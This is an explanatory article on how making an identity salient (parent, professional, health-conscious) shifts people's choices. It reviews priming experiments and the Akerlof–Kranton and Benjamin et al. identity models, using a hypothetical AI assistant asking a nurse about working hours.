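# How making an identity salient changes choices, and what that means for an AI assistant's questions

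## What identity salience is and why a question's wording matters

Identity salience is the degree to which one of a person's identities, such as parent, nurse or Catholic, is on her mind and seems relevant at a given moment. Everyone has many identities, and experiments in psychology and economics suggest that the one on a person's mind when she chooses can change her choice. If so, a question's wording matters because it can bring an identity to mind before the person answers. Doctors, pollsters and employers have long asked such questions. AI assistants now ask them too, and may act on the answer immediately.

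Imagine that Ana is a nurse and a mother, and her hospital has offered her a post with longer hours. She wants an AI assistant to draft her reply, so the assistant needs to know how many hours a week she would accept. It could ask how many she would accept "as a parent", "as a professional" or "as someone who values health". Suppose she would answer 32 to the first wording, 45 to the second and 38 to the third. The post, pay and shifts are the same in all three cases, but the hospital receives a different letter depending on which wording the assistant happened to use. Ana might well think any of these letters a fair statement of what she wants.

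### Identity, salience and prime

An identity is a description under which a person sees herself. Oyserman, Elmore and Smith (2012), in *Self, Self-Concept, and Identity*, count traits, social relations, roles and group memberships, and they include identities that lie in the past or the future, such as the person someone used to be or fears becoming. Parent and professional are role identities, which need somebody else to play the matching part: nobody is a parent without children. A social identity, as the social psychologist Henri Tajfel defined it, consists of a person's knowledge that she belongs to a group, her feelings about belonging, and her sense of how the group ranks against others. Ana has one of these too whenever she thinks of nurses as a body of people that includes her. Caring about her health looks more like a personal identity, a trait that she regards as her own. (Philosophers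 use "personal identity" for an unrelated problem, what makes someone the same person over time.)

Whether an identity is personal or social depends on the company a person is in. The encyclopedia entry *Personal and Social Identity* gives the example of intelligence, which is a personal trait when it distinguishes one individual from another and a group identity when intellectuals set themselves against "philistines". Conversely, being a Scot can be just a personal detail on a cruise where nobody is sorting people by nationality. So "someone who values health" may be a personal trait of Ana's at home and a group identity on a ward where the runners and the smokers take separate breaks.

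*Paying Attention to the Construct of Salience in Identity-Related Literature and Beyond*, a review, concludes that both of the main traditions leave the widely used term "salience" unclear. This is partly because they study different things. Sociologists who work in identity theory look for what stays constant about a person's identities across situations, while social identity theorists look at what changes. Ana's case involves the momentary sense of the word, since she is a mother all day but may not be thinking of herself as one for much of a busy shift.

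Tarrant and Butler, in a study described by Oyserman and colleagues, led British undergraduates to think of themselves either as British or as college students. Those thinking of themselves as British said they intended to drink less alcohol and eat more healthily in the coming week than those thinking of themselves as students. Every participant was both British and a student throughout, and the study changed which identity was salient. It measured stated intentions rather than what participants went on to eat and drink, but stated intentions are also all that Ana's assistant would collect.

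A prime is a cue that an experimenter uses to make an identity more salient before a choice, and participants usually don't remark on it. In *Social Identity and Preferences*, Benjamin, Choi and Strickland (2007) gave Harvard undergraduates a "background questionnaire". One version had questions about the languages the student's family spoke and how many generations had lived in the United States, which bring ethnicity to mind. The control version had questions about the school meal plan and cable television. Other experimenters have had people circle the word "I" in a text, sign their names or sit in front of a mirror, all of which bring the self to mind more generally.

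The method assumes that a prime changes the relative weight a person gives, at that moment, to an identity she already has, along with the norms that go with it (Cohn and Maréchal, 2016, *Priming in Economics*). Experimenters choose at random who sees the prime, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference in their choices can be attributed to the prime.

### Identity norms

Which way a salient identity moves a choice depends on the identity norm, the behaviour that a person thinks is expected of someone with that identity. In an experiment by Spears and colleagues, described by Oyserman and colleagues, the researchers reminded psychology students that they were psychology students. Then, with an elaborate cover story, they led some to believe that psychology students are neater than economics students, and others to believe the reverse. When the students then did some colouring,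 the first group coloured more neatly and the second more messily. All of them had the same identity in mind, and the difference came from what they thought that identity involved.

Colouring is a low-stakes task and the experimenters had just introduced the norm, so the result is limited evidence. But the same reasoning applies to Ana. "As a parent" lowers her number only if she thinks a good parent is at home in the evenings. If she thinks first of a good parent as someone who provides for the family, the same words might raise it.

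Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, call these expectations "prescriptions". They avoid the word "norms" because, in much of economics, people obey a norm to escape punishment by others. People follow prescriptions mostly to maintain their picture of themselves, and feel anxiety or discomfort when they break them. Most of the experimenters use "identity norm" in this inward sense. Ana, for example, may lower her number even when no other parent is watching.

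### Describing the chooser and describing the options

An identity frame is wording that presents a question from the standpoint of one identity. It is easily confused with the better-known gain/loss frame, which changes how the options are described. The hospital could tell Ana that the new post would bring her an extra £400 a month, or that by staying where she is she would miss out on £400 a month. Both sentences describe the same jobs and the same pay. If she accepts after hearing one and declines after hearing the other, a critic can object that equivalent descriptions should get the same answer.

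The phrase "as a parent" describes Ana differently but leaves the job unchanged. All three descriptions of her are true, but they are not equivalent, because being a parent is different from being a professional or caring about one's health. The critic's complaint therefore does not obviously apply. It may still be a mistake for her to give three different numbers, but showing this takes a further argument.

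An identity frame is also ambiguous in a way that a gain/loss frame is not. Ana could take "how many hours would you accept as a parent?" as a question about how many hours would suit her if she considered only her role as a parent. She could then answer 32 as a parent and 45 as a professional without changing her mind or contradicting herself. Or she could take it as a question about what she would accept, all things considered, and give a lower number than she otherwise would because her children are now on her mind. Salience has changed her choice only in the second case.

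If Ana gave a partial verdict and the assistant wrote it into the letter as her final position, it would have misread her. If she gave what she took to be her final position, it would have read her correctly but wrongly influenced her beforehand. A bare list of three numbers doesn't show which mistake the assistant made.

### From William James to the economists

The American psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that a man has as many social selves as there are people who recognise him, or, for practical purposes, as many as there are distinct groups whose opinion he cares about. A boy who is demure in front of his parents, for example, swears among his friends. James noticed that people mark this division in ordinary speech with the phrase "as a". One of his speakers says "As a man I pity you", then adds that as an official he must show no mercy. The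 speaker makes a separate judgement in each role and knows which one he will act on.

James also described something close to identity norms, under the heading of honour. A layman may leave a city infected with cholera, he wrote, while a priest or a doctor would think it dishonourable to go. Ana, as a nurse, would presumably feel the same as the doctor. A person's several selves might form a "discordant splitting" or a harmonious division of labour, as with a man who is tender to his children and stern to the soldiers under him. James differs from the later work in the role he gives other people. For him a social self is the recognition that a person gets from others, so different audiences bring out different selves. In Ana's case the audience stays the same and only the words change.

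Nearly a century later, the social psychologist John Turner and his colleagues built a theory around this variation. Tajfel and others had already shown how little it takes to make people behave as members of a group. Akerlof and Kranton describe experiments in which participants were randomly given labels such as "odd" and "even". Participants gave more rewards to those who shared their label, even when the choice was anonymous and didn't affect their own payoff. Turner's self-categorization theory is about when a person sees herself as a member of a group in the first place, and when as a particular individual. In *Fluidity in the self-concept*, Onorato and Turner contrast it with the view, then dominant in personality psychology, that the self is a fairly stable mental structure that governs how a person handles information about herself across situations. They describe self-perception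 as "highly variable and context-dependent".

Oyserman and colleagues argue that people feel like one stable person even while the content of the self shifts with the situation, so self-report may be of little help in detecting the shift. If they are right, we would learn little by asking Ana whether the wording swayed her.

Economists came to the subject with Akerlof and Kranton's paper. Economic models usually treat a person's choice as the one that maximises her utility, a measure of how well outcomes satisfy her preferences, and utility depends on what she and other people do. Akerlof and Kranton added a term for identity:

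$$U_j = U_j(a_j, a_{-j}, I_j), \qquad I_j = I_j(a_j, a_{-j}; c_j, \epsilon_j, P)$$

Here $a_j$ stands for the actions of person $j$ and $a_{-j}$ for everyone else's. Her self-image $I_j$ depends on those actions, the social categories $c_j$ to which she assigns herself and others, her given characteristics $\epsilon_j$, and the prescriptions $P$ for how people in each category should be and behave. If Ana takes the 45-hour post, the pay and the tiredness affect her utility directly. If she also believes that a good mother would have refused, she loses utility through $I_j$ as well, even if nobody reproaches her.

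Akerlof and Kranton allow one person to belong to several categories at once, such as woman and professional. One of their cases, from a study by Pierce, is women trial lawyers who thought of themselves as women and found that being good at the job meant acting like a man. But the equations contain no term for which category is on a person's mind at a given moment. Benjamin and colleagues extended the model to include one. In their version, a prime temporarily strengthens a person's affiliation with a category, and her choice moves towards that category's norm. This joined the two lines of work and allowed economists to study identity norms by experiment. Cohn and Maréchal trace psychology's influence back further, crediting self-categorization theory with inspiring Akerlof and Kranton, although the 2000 paper mainly refers readers to the earlier work of Tajfel and Turner.

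Akerlof and Kranton observe that some people have an incentive to manipulate other people's notions of identity, and they give cigarette advertising as an obvious case. An assistant that mentions parenthood in passing is doing something very different from a cigarette advertisement, and whoever wrote its question may not have meant to influence Ana, but someone other than Ana would still have picked the identity.

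### Three separate questions

Experiments can test whether the identity on a person's mind changes what she chooses. Oyserman's theory of identity-based motivation predicts that it does, because people prefer to act in ways that fit that identity. Turner's theory and the economists' model also predict an effect. The evidence is less clear, because priming research has a troubled record. Cohn and Maréchal, who favour the method, acknowledge that several prominent studies failed when other researchers repeated them, and that it is often hard to establish which idea a given prime has activated.

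Even if studies firmly established that identity cues change choices, that wouldn't show whether an assistant's wording has the same effect. The undergraduates in these studies mostly saw the cues in a questionnaire or a word task, then made a seemingly unrelated choice. Ana would see the identity named in the question she was answering. The question would come from software, and she could object to its wording or change her answer later in the conversation. These differences could weaken or strengthen the effect, so applying the laboratory results to an assistant is an inference.

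Even if the wording does move Ana and researchers could measure exactly how far, that would not show whether 32, 45 or 38 is best regarded as her answer and should go in the letter. Some people would look for a neutral wording that names no identity, and others would trust the answer she approves of after thinking it over. Perhaps no wording has more authority than the rest, in which case the assistant needs some other way to decide what to ask. Measurements of how people respond can inform that decision, but it also requires a philosophical argument about what makes an answer someone's own.

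## How a situation brings one identity to mind

Suppose Ana opens the hospital's email straight after a message from her son's school about a concert. The school's message is a cue that makes her identity as a parent easy to call to mind. If she thinks being a parent has a bearing on the email, she forms an idea on the spot of what a parent in her position would do, using her memory and whatever else is in front of her. She then leans towards a number of hours that fits that idea, and sees any doubts she has about the new post in the same light. The cue can fail at each step. Ana might get so many messages from the school that she hardly notices this one, or she might notice it but think the concert has nothing to do with the job.

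### Accessibility and fit

In Turner's self-categorization theory, the early steps depend on whether a category is accessible to a person and fits the situation.

Accessibility is Ana's readiness to use the category, which depends on her past experience, her current aims and how much the group matters to her. Oyserman reviews research on her own theory in *Identity-Based Motivation and the Motivational Consequences of Difficulty* (2024), and writes that an identity becomes more accessible when it has been on a person's mind often or recently. Years of nursing make "nurse" accessible to Ana on most days, and the school's message makes "parent" accessible this morning.

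Comparative fit is a matter of whether the category sorts the people present in a sensible way. Turner and his colleagues expressed it as a ratio:

$$\text{meta-contrast ratio} = \frac{\text{average difference between members of the category and the others present}}{\text{average difference among members of the category}}$$

In a hypothetical ward meeting about working hours, Ana, a nurse with children, wants 34 hours a week. Another nurse with children wants 35, and a nurse without children wants 36. A manager with children wants everyone to work 46 hours, and a manager without children wants 48. The nurses differ from the managers by 12 hours on average and from one another by about 1.3, a ratio of 9. The parents differ from the non-parents by 7 hours on average and from one another by 8, a ratio of about 0.9. In this meeting Ana is much more likely to see herself as a nurse than as a parent,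 although people often think of working hours as a parents' issue.

Normative fit is whether the differences run in the direction Ana expects. If the nurses were asking for 48 hours and the managers for 34, the ratio for "nurse" could be just as high, but the pattern would contradict what she believes about nurses and managers, and she would be less likely to attribute it to their jobs. A category has to be accessible as well as fit the situation, so "left-handed people" might divide the meeting perfectly and still never occur to her.

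In *Identity-Based Motivation*, Oyserman (2015) proposes that an identity on people's minds affects what they do only if it seems relevant to what they could do now. With Destin and Novin, she tested this on first-year college students, who read a description of college as the start of either continued academic success or a decline. They then wrote about a future self that they either hoped for or wanted to avoid. Students engaged more with schoolwork and planned to start sooner when they wrote about a hoped-for self after reading about success, or a feared self after reading about decline. Self-categorization theory focuses on the other people in the room, but Oyserman's experiment shows that people's prospects can also make an identity seem relevant.

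### The three parts of identity-based motivation

In the first part of Oyserman's theory, which she calls dynamic construction, people put their identities together in context, so the situation affects which identity comes to mind, what it seems to involve and how certain they feel of it. Action-readiness is the readiness to act in ways that fit the identity that has come to mind, and procedural-readiness is the readiness to interpret experience in ways that fit it. People also infer who they are partly from what they find themselves doing.

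Oyserman, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *An Identity-Based Motivation Framework for Self-Regulation*, illustrate action-readiness with an experiment by Woodzicka and LaFrance. Women who had answered a job advertisement came to an interview in which a man asked them questions such as whether they had a boyfriend. Other women only read about such an interview and predicted how they would respond. The readers expected to be assertive, or even to leave, but the women in the interview stayed, smiled and answered. Oyserman and colleagues conclude that "job seeker" called for different actions in the two settings. The readers may instead have been poor at predicting what they would do with a job at stake. Either way, the number Ana gives at her kitchen table may differ from the one she would give the ward manager in person.

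The most distinctive part of the theory is about how people interpret difficulty. When a task or goal feels hard to think about, a person can take this as a sign that it matters to her or as a sign that it isn't for her and she should try something else. Oyserman calls these readings difficulty-as-importance and difficulty-as-impossibility. When her life as a whole feels hard, she may believe that the difficulty is improving her character. Oyserman does not rank these readings, since giving up can be sensible. People's scores on the importance and impossibility scales are uncorrelated, so agreeing with one of those two readings doesn't imply rejecting the other.

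Suppose Ana finds it hard to picture a 45-hour week. The theory predicts that if she has her profession in mind, and the post feels like a natural step for a nurse like her, she will tend to take the difficulty as proof that the post is worth having. If she has her children in mind, and the post feels like something other people do, she will tend to take the same difficulty as a reason to refuse. An identity could therefore affect her answer by changing how she interprets the difficulty, even if it doesn't bring a number to mind.

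Some experiments have directly changed how people interpret difficulty. Eighth graders (aged about 13) who read and rated four statements linking difficulty with importance did better on a standardised test than others who read four statements linking it with impossibility. In an experiment by Oyserman, Fryberg and Yoder (2007), American Indian adults listed ways in which their group resembles white middle-class Americans. The researchers asked some for a few similarities, which is easy, and others for many, which is hard. Those with the hard task were afterwards less certain that healthy behaviour was part of who they are, had less faith in measures to improve health, and were more fatalistic about their own health. Although the list had nothing to do with health, the participants carried the feeling of difficulty over to their thinking about health, according to Oyserman, because people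 notice that thinking is hard without necessarily noticing why.

### Selecting an identity and shaping what it means

According to dynamic construction, a cue selects among the identities a person already has and also shapes what an identity seems to involve and which norms go with it. In 2017, Oyserman and colleagues called the evidence for selection "quite robust" and the evidence for shaping "emerging".

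*If 'we' can succeed, 'I' can too* (Elmore and Oyserman, 2012) describes the rest of the 2007 research on health, which mostly concerns selection. The researchers asked low-income and minority eighth graders about their social class and racial-ethnic identities either before or after a quiz on healthy behaviour. Those asked before the quiz did worse on it. In a repeat with a different measure, students asked about their identities first were also more fatalistic about their future health. Further experiments found the harm only among participants who already saw unhealthy behaviour as something people in their group do. American Indian, Hispanic and African American undergraduates at Stanford had likewise rated healthy behaviour as more common among white middle-class Americans, while white undergraduates had not. These ratings measured beliefs about groups, not the groups' actual health.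 The participants already held such beliefs, and the questions about identity only made them more salient.

Tarrant and Butler compared the effects of bringing "British" and "student" to mind among British students. They also tested how a comparison shapes an identity by keeping "British" the same and changing the group it was contrasted with. Students who thought of themselves as British in contrast to Americans, whom they regarded as less healthy, were more willing to plan for a healthy lifestyle than those who contrasted themselves with the Japanese, whom they regarded as healthier. The contrast changed what being British seemed to involve.

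Elmore and Oyserman tried to do the same with gender. They studied 149 eighth graders in six maths classes at a Detroit-area middle school. About half were African American and 68% qualified for free or cheaper school lunches. Each student's booklet opened with one of four graphs based on census data for Michigan. One graph showed average income for everyone, and another showed the high-school graduation rate for everyone. The other two split these figures by gender, and showed either that men earn more or that women graduate at a higher rate. The students then listed what they expected to be, and wanted to avoid being, in the coming year. They also tried to make the number 36 out of 2, 3 and 7 in as many ways as they could.

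Students who had seen their own gender doing better listed about 3.8 school-related identities on average, compared with between 3.2 and 3.3 for those who had seen no gender information. Among those who had seen the other gender doing better, girls listed 3.1 and boys 2.6. On the maths problem, boys made 4.2 attempts after seeing that men earn more and 2.3 after seeing that women graduate more. The graphs made no significant difference for girls. Elmore and Oyserman suggest that the problem may have been too easy to reveal differences among the girls, or that boys are more sensitive to cues about gender.

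The main results were significant at the 5% level, but the test compared the students who saw their own gender succeed with all the others pooled. Comparing the two gendered graphs would test the claim about content better, because both bring gender to mind. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that a boy who learns that men earn more might raise his expectations because he has learned something about his own prospects, even if his idea of what boys are like hasn't changed.

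A cue can also change how certain an identity feels. Nurra and Oyserman (2018), in *From future self to current action*, ran five studies with 641 pupils in French schools. In one, they asked 65 sixth graders to write about the adult they wanted to become. Half read that adulthood is near, and half that it is far off. Both descriptions are true of an eleven-year-old. The pupils then chose one of eight pairs of circles, with different amounts of overlap, to represent their present and adult selves. The "near" group chose more overlap, averaging 5.5 against 4.0. In another study, of 116 fourth and fifth graders, the "near" group correctly identified an average of 3.03 of five shapes in a geometry exercise, and the "far" group 2.76.

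Another study involved 173 pupils in their last year of school. Some read that imagining oneself as an adult means imagining the same person, and others read that it means imagining a different person. Three months later, the first group averaged 11.45 out of 20 in their main subject and the second group averaged 10.69. The difference had disappeared by six months.

In both studies of schoolwork, the control group's results fell between the other two groups' and did not differ significantly from either, so we can't tell whether "near" helped, "far" hurt, or both. The effects were also mostly modest. Nurra and Oyserman planned their samples for a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but in three of the first four studies the difference was between 0.3 and 0.5. Their main p-values ran from 0.019 to 0.050, close to the usual threshold of 0.05. In a wider review, *Future Self to Current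 Action*, Oyserman and Horowitz (2022) acknowledge that studies of future selves give conflicting results.

It would help if independent researchers repeated these experiments with larger samples. Oyserman noted in 2015 that much of the research came from her and her students because the theory was fairly new. She also co-authored the later repetitions that she and her colleagues cite for their experiments on difficulty, which used community-college and middle-school students. Tarrant and Butler worked separately from her group, as did Spears and colleagues with their colouring task, but they used their own procedures. Their results support the general idea that content can shift, but they don't confirm what Oyserman's group found with graphs or with "near" and "far".

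### Why shaping makes it harder to say which self answered

If cues only select among views Ana already holds, it is fairly clear which self answered. She has a parent's view of the post, a professional's view and so on, and 32 is the parent's view. She could write down what each identity recommends and decide how much each should count. An assistant that asked her again next week "as a parent" could expect to hear 32 again, provided her circumstances were the same.

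If cues also shape the content of an identity, the same person can sincerely give different answers "as a parent". Suppose Ana has just been talking to her sister, who gave up work when her children were small. Ana sees herself as the parent who provides, by comparison, and answers 38. On another day she has been talking to a colleague who works nights and rarely sees his children, so she sees herself as the parent who is at home and answers 30.

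Recording the identity named in a question therefore doesn't fully record the standpoint from which Ana answered. Asking her again doesn't check the first answer the way measuring a table twice checks its length, because the second question comes in a new setting and may produce a new idea of what a parent should do. Comparisons between identities also become less certain, since part of the gap between the parent's 32 and the professional's 45 might be due to whom she had been talking to before each question.

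A sceptic could reply that shaping is just selection on a finer scale. Perhaps Ana already had two ideas of a good parent, one who provides and one who is home in the evenings, and her sister and her colleague each reminded her of one. The experiments don't rule this out. The Michigan students had probably heard before that men tend to earn more and that girls tend to do better at school, so the graphs may have reminded them of one of these beliefs. Oyserman herself wrote that it was unclear how much of the content of their identities people retrieve from memory and how much they create in context.

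The dispute makes little difference to the assistant's immediate problem, since "parent" is too coarse a label on either view. It matters more for whether Ana had an answer before anyone asked. If she has several stored views, a patient questioner could in principle find them all. If she makes some of them up in response to the question, there is no complete list to find, because each new wording could add to it. She might still approve of one answer on reflection, but that wouldn't mean she had held it all along.

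### Feeling stable and being stable

Oyserman describes the combination of feeling like one stable person and being sensitive to context as "a design feature, not a flaw". Someone who feels that she knows who she is and what her future self will want can commit to goals that take years, while identities that vary with the situation let her adapt to it.

She and her colleagues also offer an explanation for the feeling. People have so many memories of themselves that they can find examples to support almost any description. An identity suggested by a situation therefore comes to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the identity was there all along. Ana can remember many evenings when she put her children first and many when she stayed late on the ward, so both 32 and 45 can feel like what she has always thought.

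There is also good evidence that people's identities are fairly stable. In their 2012 chapter, Oyserman and colleagues cite research in which college students rated the importance of six roles, such as coursework and dating, at three points in their first semester, and the ratings changed little. They also cite a study by Altschul, Oyserman and Bybee, who measured the racial-ethnic identity of African American and Latino pupils four times over two school years, including the move to high school. Its content was fairly stable, and it predicted the pupils' later grades. Other experimenters have given people feedback that contradicts their picture of themselves, and found that they tend to ignore it, reinterpret it or distance themselves from whoever gave it. Personality psychologists have long found that adults largely keep their position relative to other people on broad traits and values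 over the years.

Oyserman and her co-authors reply that a person's sense of self can look stable because their surroundings are stable. A pupil who moves to a new school may find that it feels much like the old one, so the same identities come to mind with the same content. This reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test in ordinary life. When researchers find that people stay the same, a defender of the theory can say that the situations must have felt the same, unless somebody has separately measured how similar the situations felt.

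A 1986 experiment by Markus and Kunda suggests that people's picture of themselves may stay stable even when a situation changes which parts of it come to mind first. They led American college women to believe that their tastes were either just like other people's or unusual. The women then sorted words such as "unique" and "average" into "me" and "not me". The manipulation made no difference to which words they chose, but women led to believe they were like everyone else were quicker to claim the words about being different. Quick choices may therefore depend more on what comes to mind first than on what people would say about themselves given time.

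Research on traits also mostly measures whether people keep their rank order, while experiments on cues measure whether an average moves. Suppose that Ana would say 32 hours with her children in mind and 45 with her profession in mind, and that a colleague, Ben, would say 40 and 50. If a researcher asked them both in the same way every year, Ana would reliably want fewer hours than Ben, and the researcher could fairly call that a stable difference in what they value. But the assistant still wouldn't know whether to write 32 or 45 in Ana's letter.

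## A formula for how far a salient identity moves a choice

Benjamin and colleagues built a model in which a salient identity draws a choice part of the way towards its norm, and they worked out how far. A person in the model chooses an amount, $x$. They were interested in patience and caution with money, but $x$ could equally be the number of hours a week that Ana is willing to work. Her baseline preference, $x_0$, is the amount she would choose if no identity norm had any weight. The identity norm, $x_C$, is the amount she thinks people in social category $C$ should choose. She picks the $x$ that gives her the highest utility:

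$$U = -(1-w(s))(x-x_0)^2 - w(s)(x-x_C)^2$$

Here $s$ is the strength of her affiliation with the category, and $w(s)$ is the weight that the category gets in her decision. The weight is 0 for someone with no affiliation, rises as affiliation grows, and never exceeds 1. Each half of the formula is a penalty for ending up away from one of the two amounts, so the best she can do is to keep the total penalty as small as possible. To find that point, differentiate $U$ with respect to $x$ and set the result to zero:

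$$-2(1-w)(x-x_0) - 2w(x-x_C) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x^* = (1-w)\,x_0 + w\,x_C$$

Her choice, $x^*$, is a weighted average of what she would want anyway and what the norm prescribes.

This example uses new, simpler numbers for Ana. She would work 50 hours if no identity had any weight, and she thinks someone who values health should work 40. On an ordinary day the health norm has a weight of 0.2, so she says 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48. Her total penalty at 48 hours is 16, compared with 20 if she ignored the norm and said 50, or 80 if she followed it completely and said 40.

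She compromises because the model squares the distances. The penalty for the first hour away from 50 is very small, so she moves a little even when the norm has a small weight. If the penalties grew in proportion to distance, she would say 50 whenever the norm's weight was below a half and 40 whenever it was above. A cue that raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would then have no effect. Squaring the distances is an assumption, so the gradual shift towards the norm comes partly from that assumption.

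### What a prime does to the answer

Each person's affiliation has a usual strength, and a prime adds a small amount, $\epsilon$, to it for a while. The formula for her choice can be rewritten as $x^* = x_0 + w(s)(x_C - x_0)$, in which only $w$ depends on $s$. The shift is therefore roughly

$$x^*(s+\epsilon) - x^*(s) \approx \epsilon\, w'(s)\,(x_C - x_0)$$

where $w'(s)$ is the rate at which the weight rises with affiliation. A prime moves a choice further when the cue is stronger, when the weight responds more readily, and when the norm is further from the baseline.

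Suppose the words "as someone who values health" raise the weight of Ana's health norm from 0.2 to 0.5. Her answer is now 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45 hours. The weight has risen by 0.3 and the norm is 10 hours below her baseline, so her answer falls by 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours.

In the model, a passing reminder and a lasting commitment both raise $s$, so Benjamin and colleagues regard a prime as a way to learn how a permanently stronger affiliation would affect behaviour. Treating the two alike is convenient, but a woman who has just read a leaflet about sleep may not reason like one who has organised her life around her health for years.

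The direction of the shift depends only on whether the norm is above or below the baseline. If Ana's answer falls, her health norm must be below her baseline, even if we know neither number. Psychologists usually test the theory by priming an identity whose norm they already know. Benjamin and colleagues instead assumed the theory was correct and primed identities whose norms were in dispute, to infer the norms from the responses. They also argue that the direction found in a laboratory should hold in the wider population, even if baselines and affiliations differ, as long as the norm is on the same side of the baseline in both groups.

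That proviso matters. Carla, a colleague of Ana's, would like to work 30 hours but thinks a healthy person works 40. With the same weights as Ana, she says 32 on an ordinary day and 35 after the cue. Averaging the two women's answers would show no effect, although the cue moved each answer by 3 hours, in opposite directions. But if Carla thinks of 40 as an upper limit, working 30 breaks no norm and the cue shouldn't change her answer. The formula can't represent this, because it penalises her equally for being above or below the norm.

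Benjamin, Choi and Fisher (2010) acknowledge in *Religious Identity and Economic Behavior* that the direction of a shift is easier to interpret than its size, or than the lack of any shift. If Ana said 48 both times, her health norm might be the same as her baseline, the cue might have been too weak, or the weight she gives the norm might already have been near its maximum.

### Why a strong identifier need not move more

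*We Do What We Are*, by Chen, Urminsky and Yu, notes that the usual predictors of whether someone acts on an identity are how salient it is and how important it is to them. In the model, people with stronger affiliations do choose closer to the norm, but a prime's effect depends on how much further the weight can rise. A health cue may therefore not have the most effect on the people who care most about their health.

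Suppose, for illustration, that $w(s) = s/(1+s)$, which rises quickly and then flattens. Ana's usual strength is then 0.25, and the question adds 0.75, which raises her weight from 0.2 to 0.5. A nurse with the same baseline and norm but a strength of 4 already has a weight of 0.8, and she says 42 before anyone mentions health. The same cue raises her weight to about 0.83 and lowers her answer by about a quarter of an hour, a much smaller change than Ana's even though she cares far more about health.

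The same curve shows that the approximate formula is accurate only for weak cues. For Ana it predicts a fall of 4.8 hours instead of 3, because it assumes the curve stays as steep as it is at the start.

A curve that steepens gives the opposite result. If $w(s) = s^2$, for strengths up to 1, a cue of 0.1 lowers the answer by half an hour for someone at 0.2 and by 1.7 hours for someone at 0.8. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that checking whether strong identifiers respond more doesn't test the theory, since either result is compatible with it. They are right about the mathematics, but this also means one fewer test could disprove the theory. Predicting how strong identifiers will respond would require measuring the shape of $w$ separately.

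### Two identities at once

Ana's difficulty is that several identities bear on the same decision. The following extension to two identities is this reference's own and not part of Benjamin and colleagues' model. Add a second norm with its own weight, and take both weights out of the share that would otherwise go to the baseline:

$$x^* = (1-w_1-w_2)\,x_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le 1$$

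Suppose the health norm $x_1$ is 40 and the professional norm $x_2$ is 60, since Ana thinks that a committed professional works long weeks. With both weights at 0.2, she says 0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 50. This is her baseline, even though norms account for 40% of the decision, because the two norms have equal weight and are equally far from 50 in opposite directions. If the assistant mentions health and the health weight rises to 0.5, she says 15 + 20 + 12 = 47. If it mentions her profession and the professional weight rises to 0.5 instead, she says 15 + 8 + 30 = 53, a difference of 6 hours that comes only from the wording.

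A question that names both identities can still shift the answer. If both weights rise to 0.5, Ana's answer is 50 again, but only because her two norms are equally far from her baseline. If her professional norm were 70, she would say 52 on an ordinary day and 55 after a question that named both.

Other people's identities conflict in the same way. Cadsby, Servátka and Song (2013), in *How competitive are female professionals?*, studied MBA students for whom professional and family identities might pull in opposite directions. The closest published relative of the two-identity formula is in a paper by McHardy and Ratcliffe (2019), in *Identity conflict*, who model a person trying to satisfy two groups, such as her family and her sports team. Their solution is also a weighted average of her own taste and the two norms, but they divide by the sum of the weights:

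$$x^* = \frac{a\,x_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2}{a + b_1 + b_2}$$

With $a$ at 0.6 and the norms' weights at 0.2, Ana says 50 as before. Raising the health weight to 0.5 gives 47.7, and raising the professional weight instead gives 52.3. The shifts are smaller because the weights now add up to 1.3, so a norm with a weight of 0.5 has only about 38% of the decision instead of half. McHardy and Ratcliffe's version also works for very strong cues, whereas in the simpler formula, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 would leave the baseline with an impossible share of minus 0.2.

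The two formulas can predict moves in opposite directions. Suppose that Ana's health norm is 52, just above her baseline of 50, and that her professional norm of 60 has a weight of 0.4. With the health weight at 0.2, her answer is 54.4. When a cue raises that weight to 0.5, the simpler formula moves her answer up to 55, while McHardy and Ratcliffe's moves it down to 53.8. In their formula, a cue moves her answer from its current value towards the norm, and 54.4 is above 52. So when a second identity also has weight, a fall in her answer shows that the cued norm is below her baseline only if the cue takes its extra weight from the baseline alone.

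Both calculations assume that mentioning health leaves the strength of Ana's professional identity unchanged. Benjamin, Choi and Fisher checked something similar before their experiments on religion. They gave 91 students a word puzzle, which contained religious words for some of them, and then asked each student to list the five most important aspects of their identity. Of those who saw the religious words, 47% listed a religious identity, compared with 25% of the others. The puzzle made no significant difference to how often students listed their gender, nationality, politics or any other identity. With only 91 students, the check could have missed modest changes. Religion may also be easier to isolate than health, because a nurse's profession is itself about health.

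McHardy and Ratcliffe also point out that norms need not conflict if each group cares about a different thing. Perhaps Ana's health norm is about avoiding night shifts, and her professional norm is about taking responsibility for a ward. She could then satisfy both with 45 daytime hours in a senior post. A question that asks only for a number of hours puts both norms on one scale and creates a conflict that a question about shifts and duties might have avoided.

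### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, a cue can change an identity's weight but not its norm. The experiments on shaping suggest that a cue can also alter what an identity seems to involve. Suppose that a mention of health reminds Ana of a colleague who works 60 hours and runs marathons, so her health norm moves from 40 to 48 as its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Her answer rises from 48 to 49. Someone relying on the formula would conclude that her health norm is above her baseline, when it has been below it throughout.

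A cue may also bring more than one norm to mind. In *The Use of Identity Primes to Explain Behavioral Differences Between Groups*, van Hoorn (2017) argues that an identity prime can make several traits of a group salient together, so a shift in choices doesn't show which trait caused it. For instance, priming Asian Americans with their ethnicity might change how they approach risk because of a cultural norm or because it reminds them of their group's social status.

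The baseline may also change. *Us vs. Them* (2026) proposes that when a conflict between groups is salient, people form different beliefs about disputed social issues, even without new information. If something similar happened to Ana, thinking of herself as someone who values health might convince her that long shifts are more harmful than she had thought. Her baseline would then fall as the norm's weight rose. Bisin and Verdier (2026), in *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission*, observe that models of this kind usually treat people's traits and categories as fixed. They are concerned with change over generations, but the same simplification applies to a single conversation.

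Affiliation may be less definite than the single number $s$ implies. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) write that people are often unsure how much their work matters to them compared with their family, and that those whose identity is least secure, such as recent converts, are often the most zealous in affirming it. A nurse who doubts her commitment might therefore give a higher number of hours than one who takes it for granted, although in the model the more committed nurse is closer to the norm.

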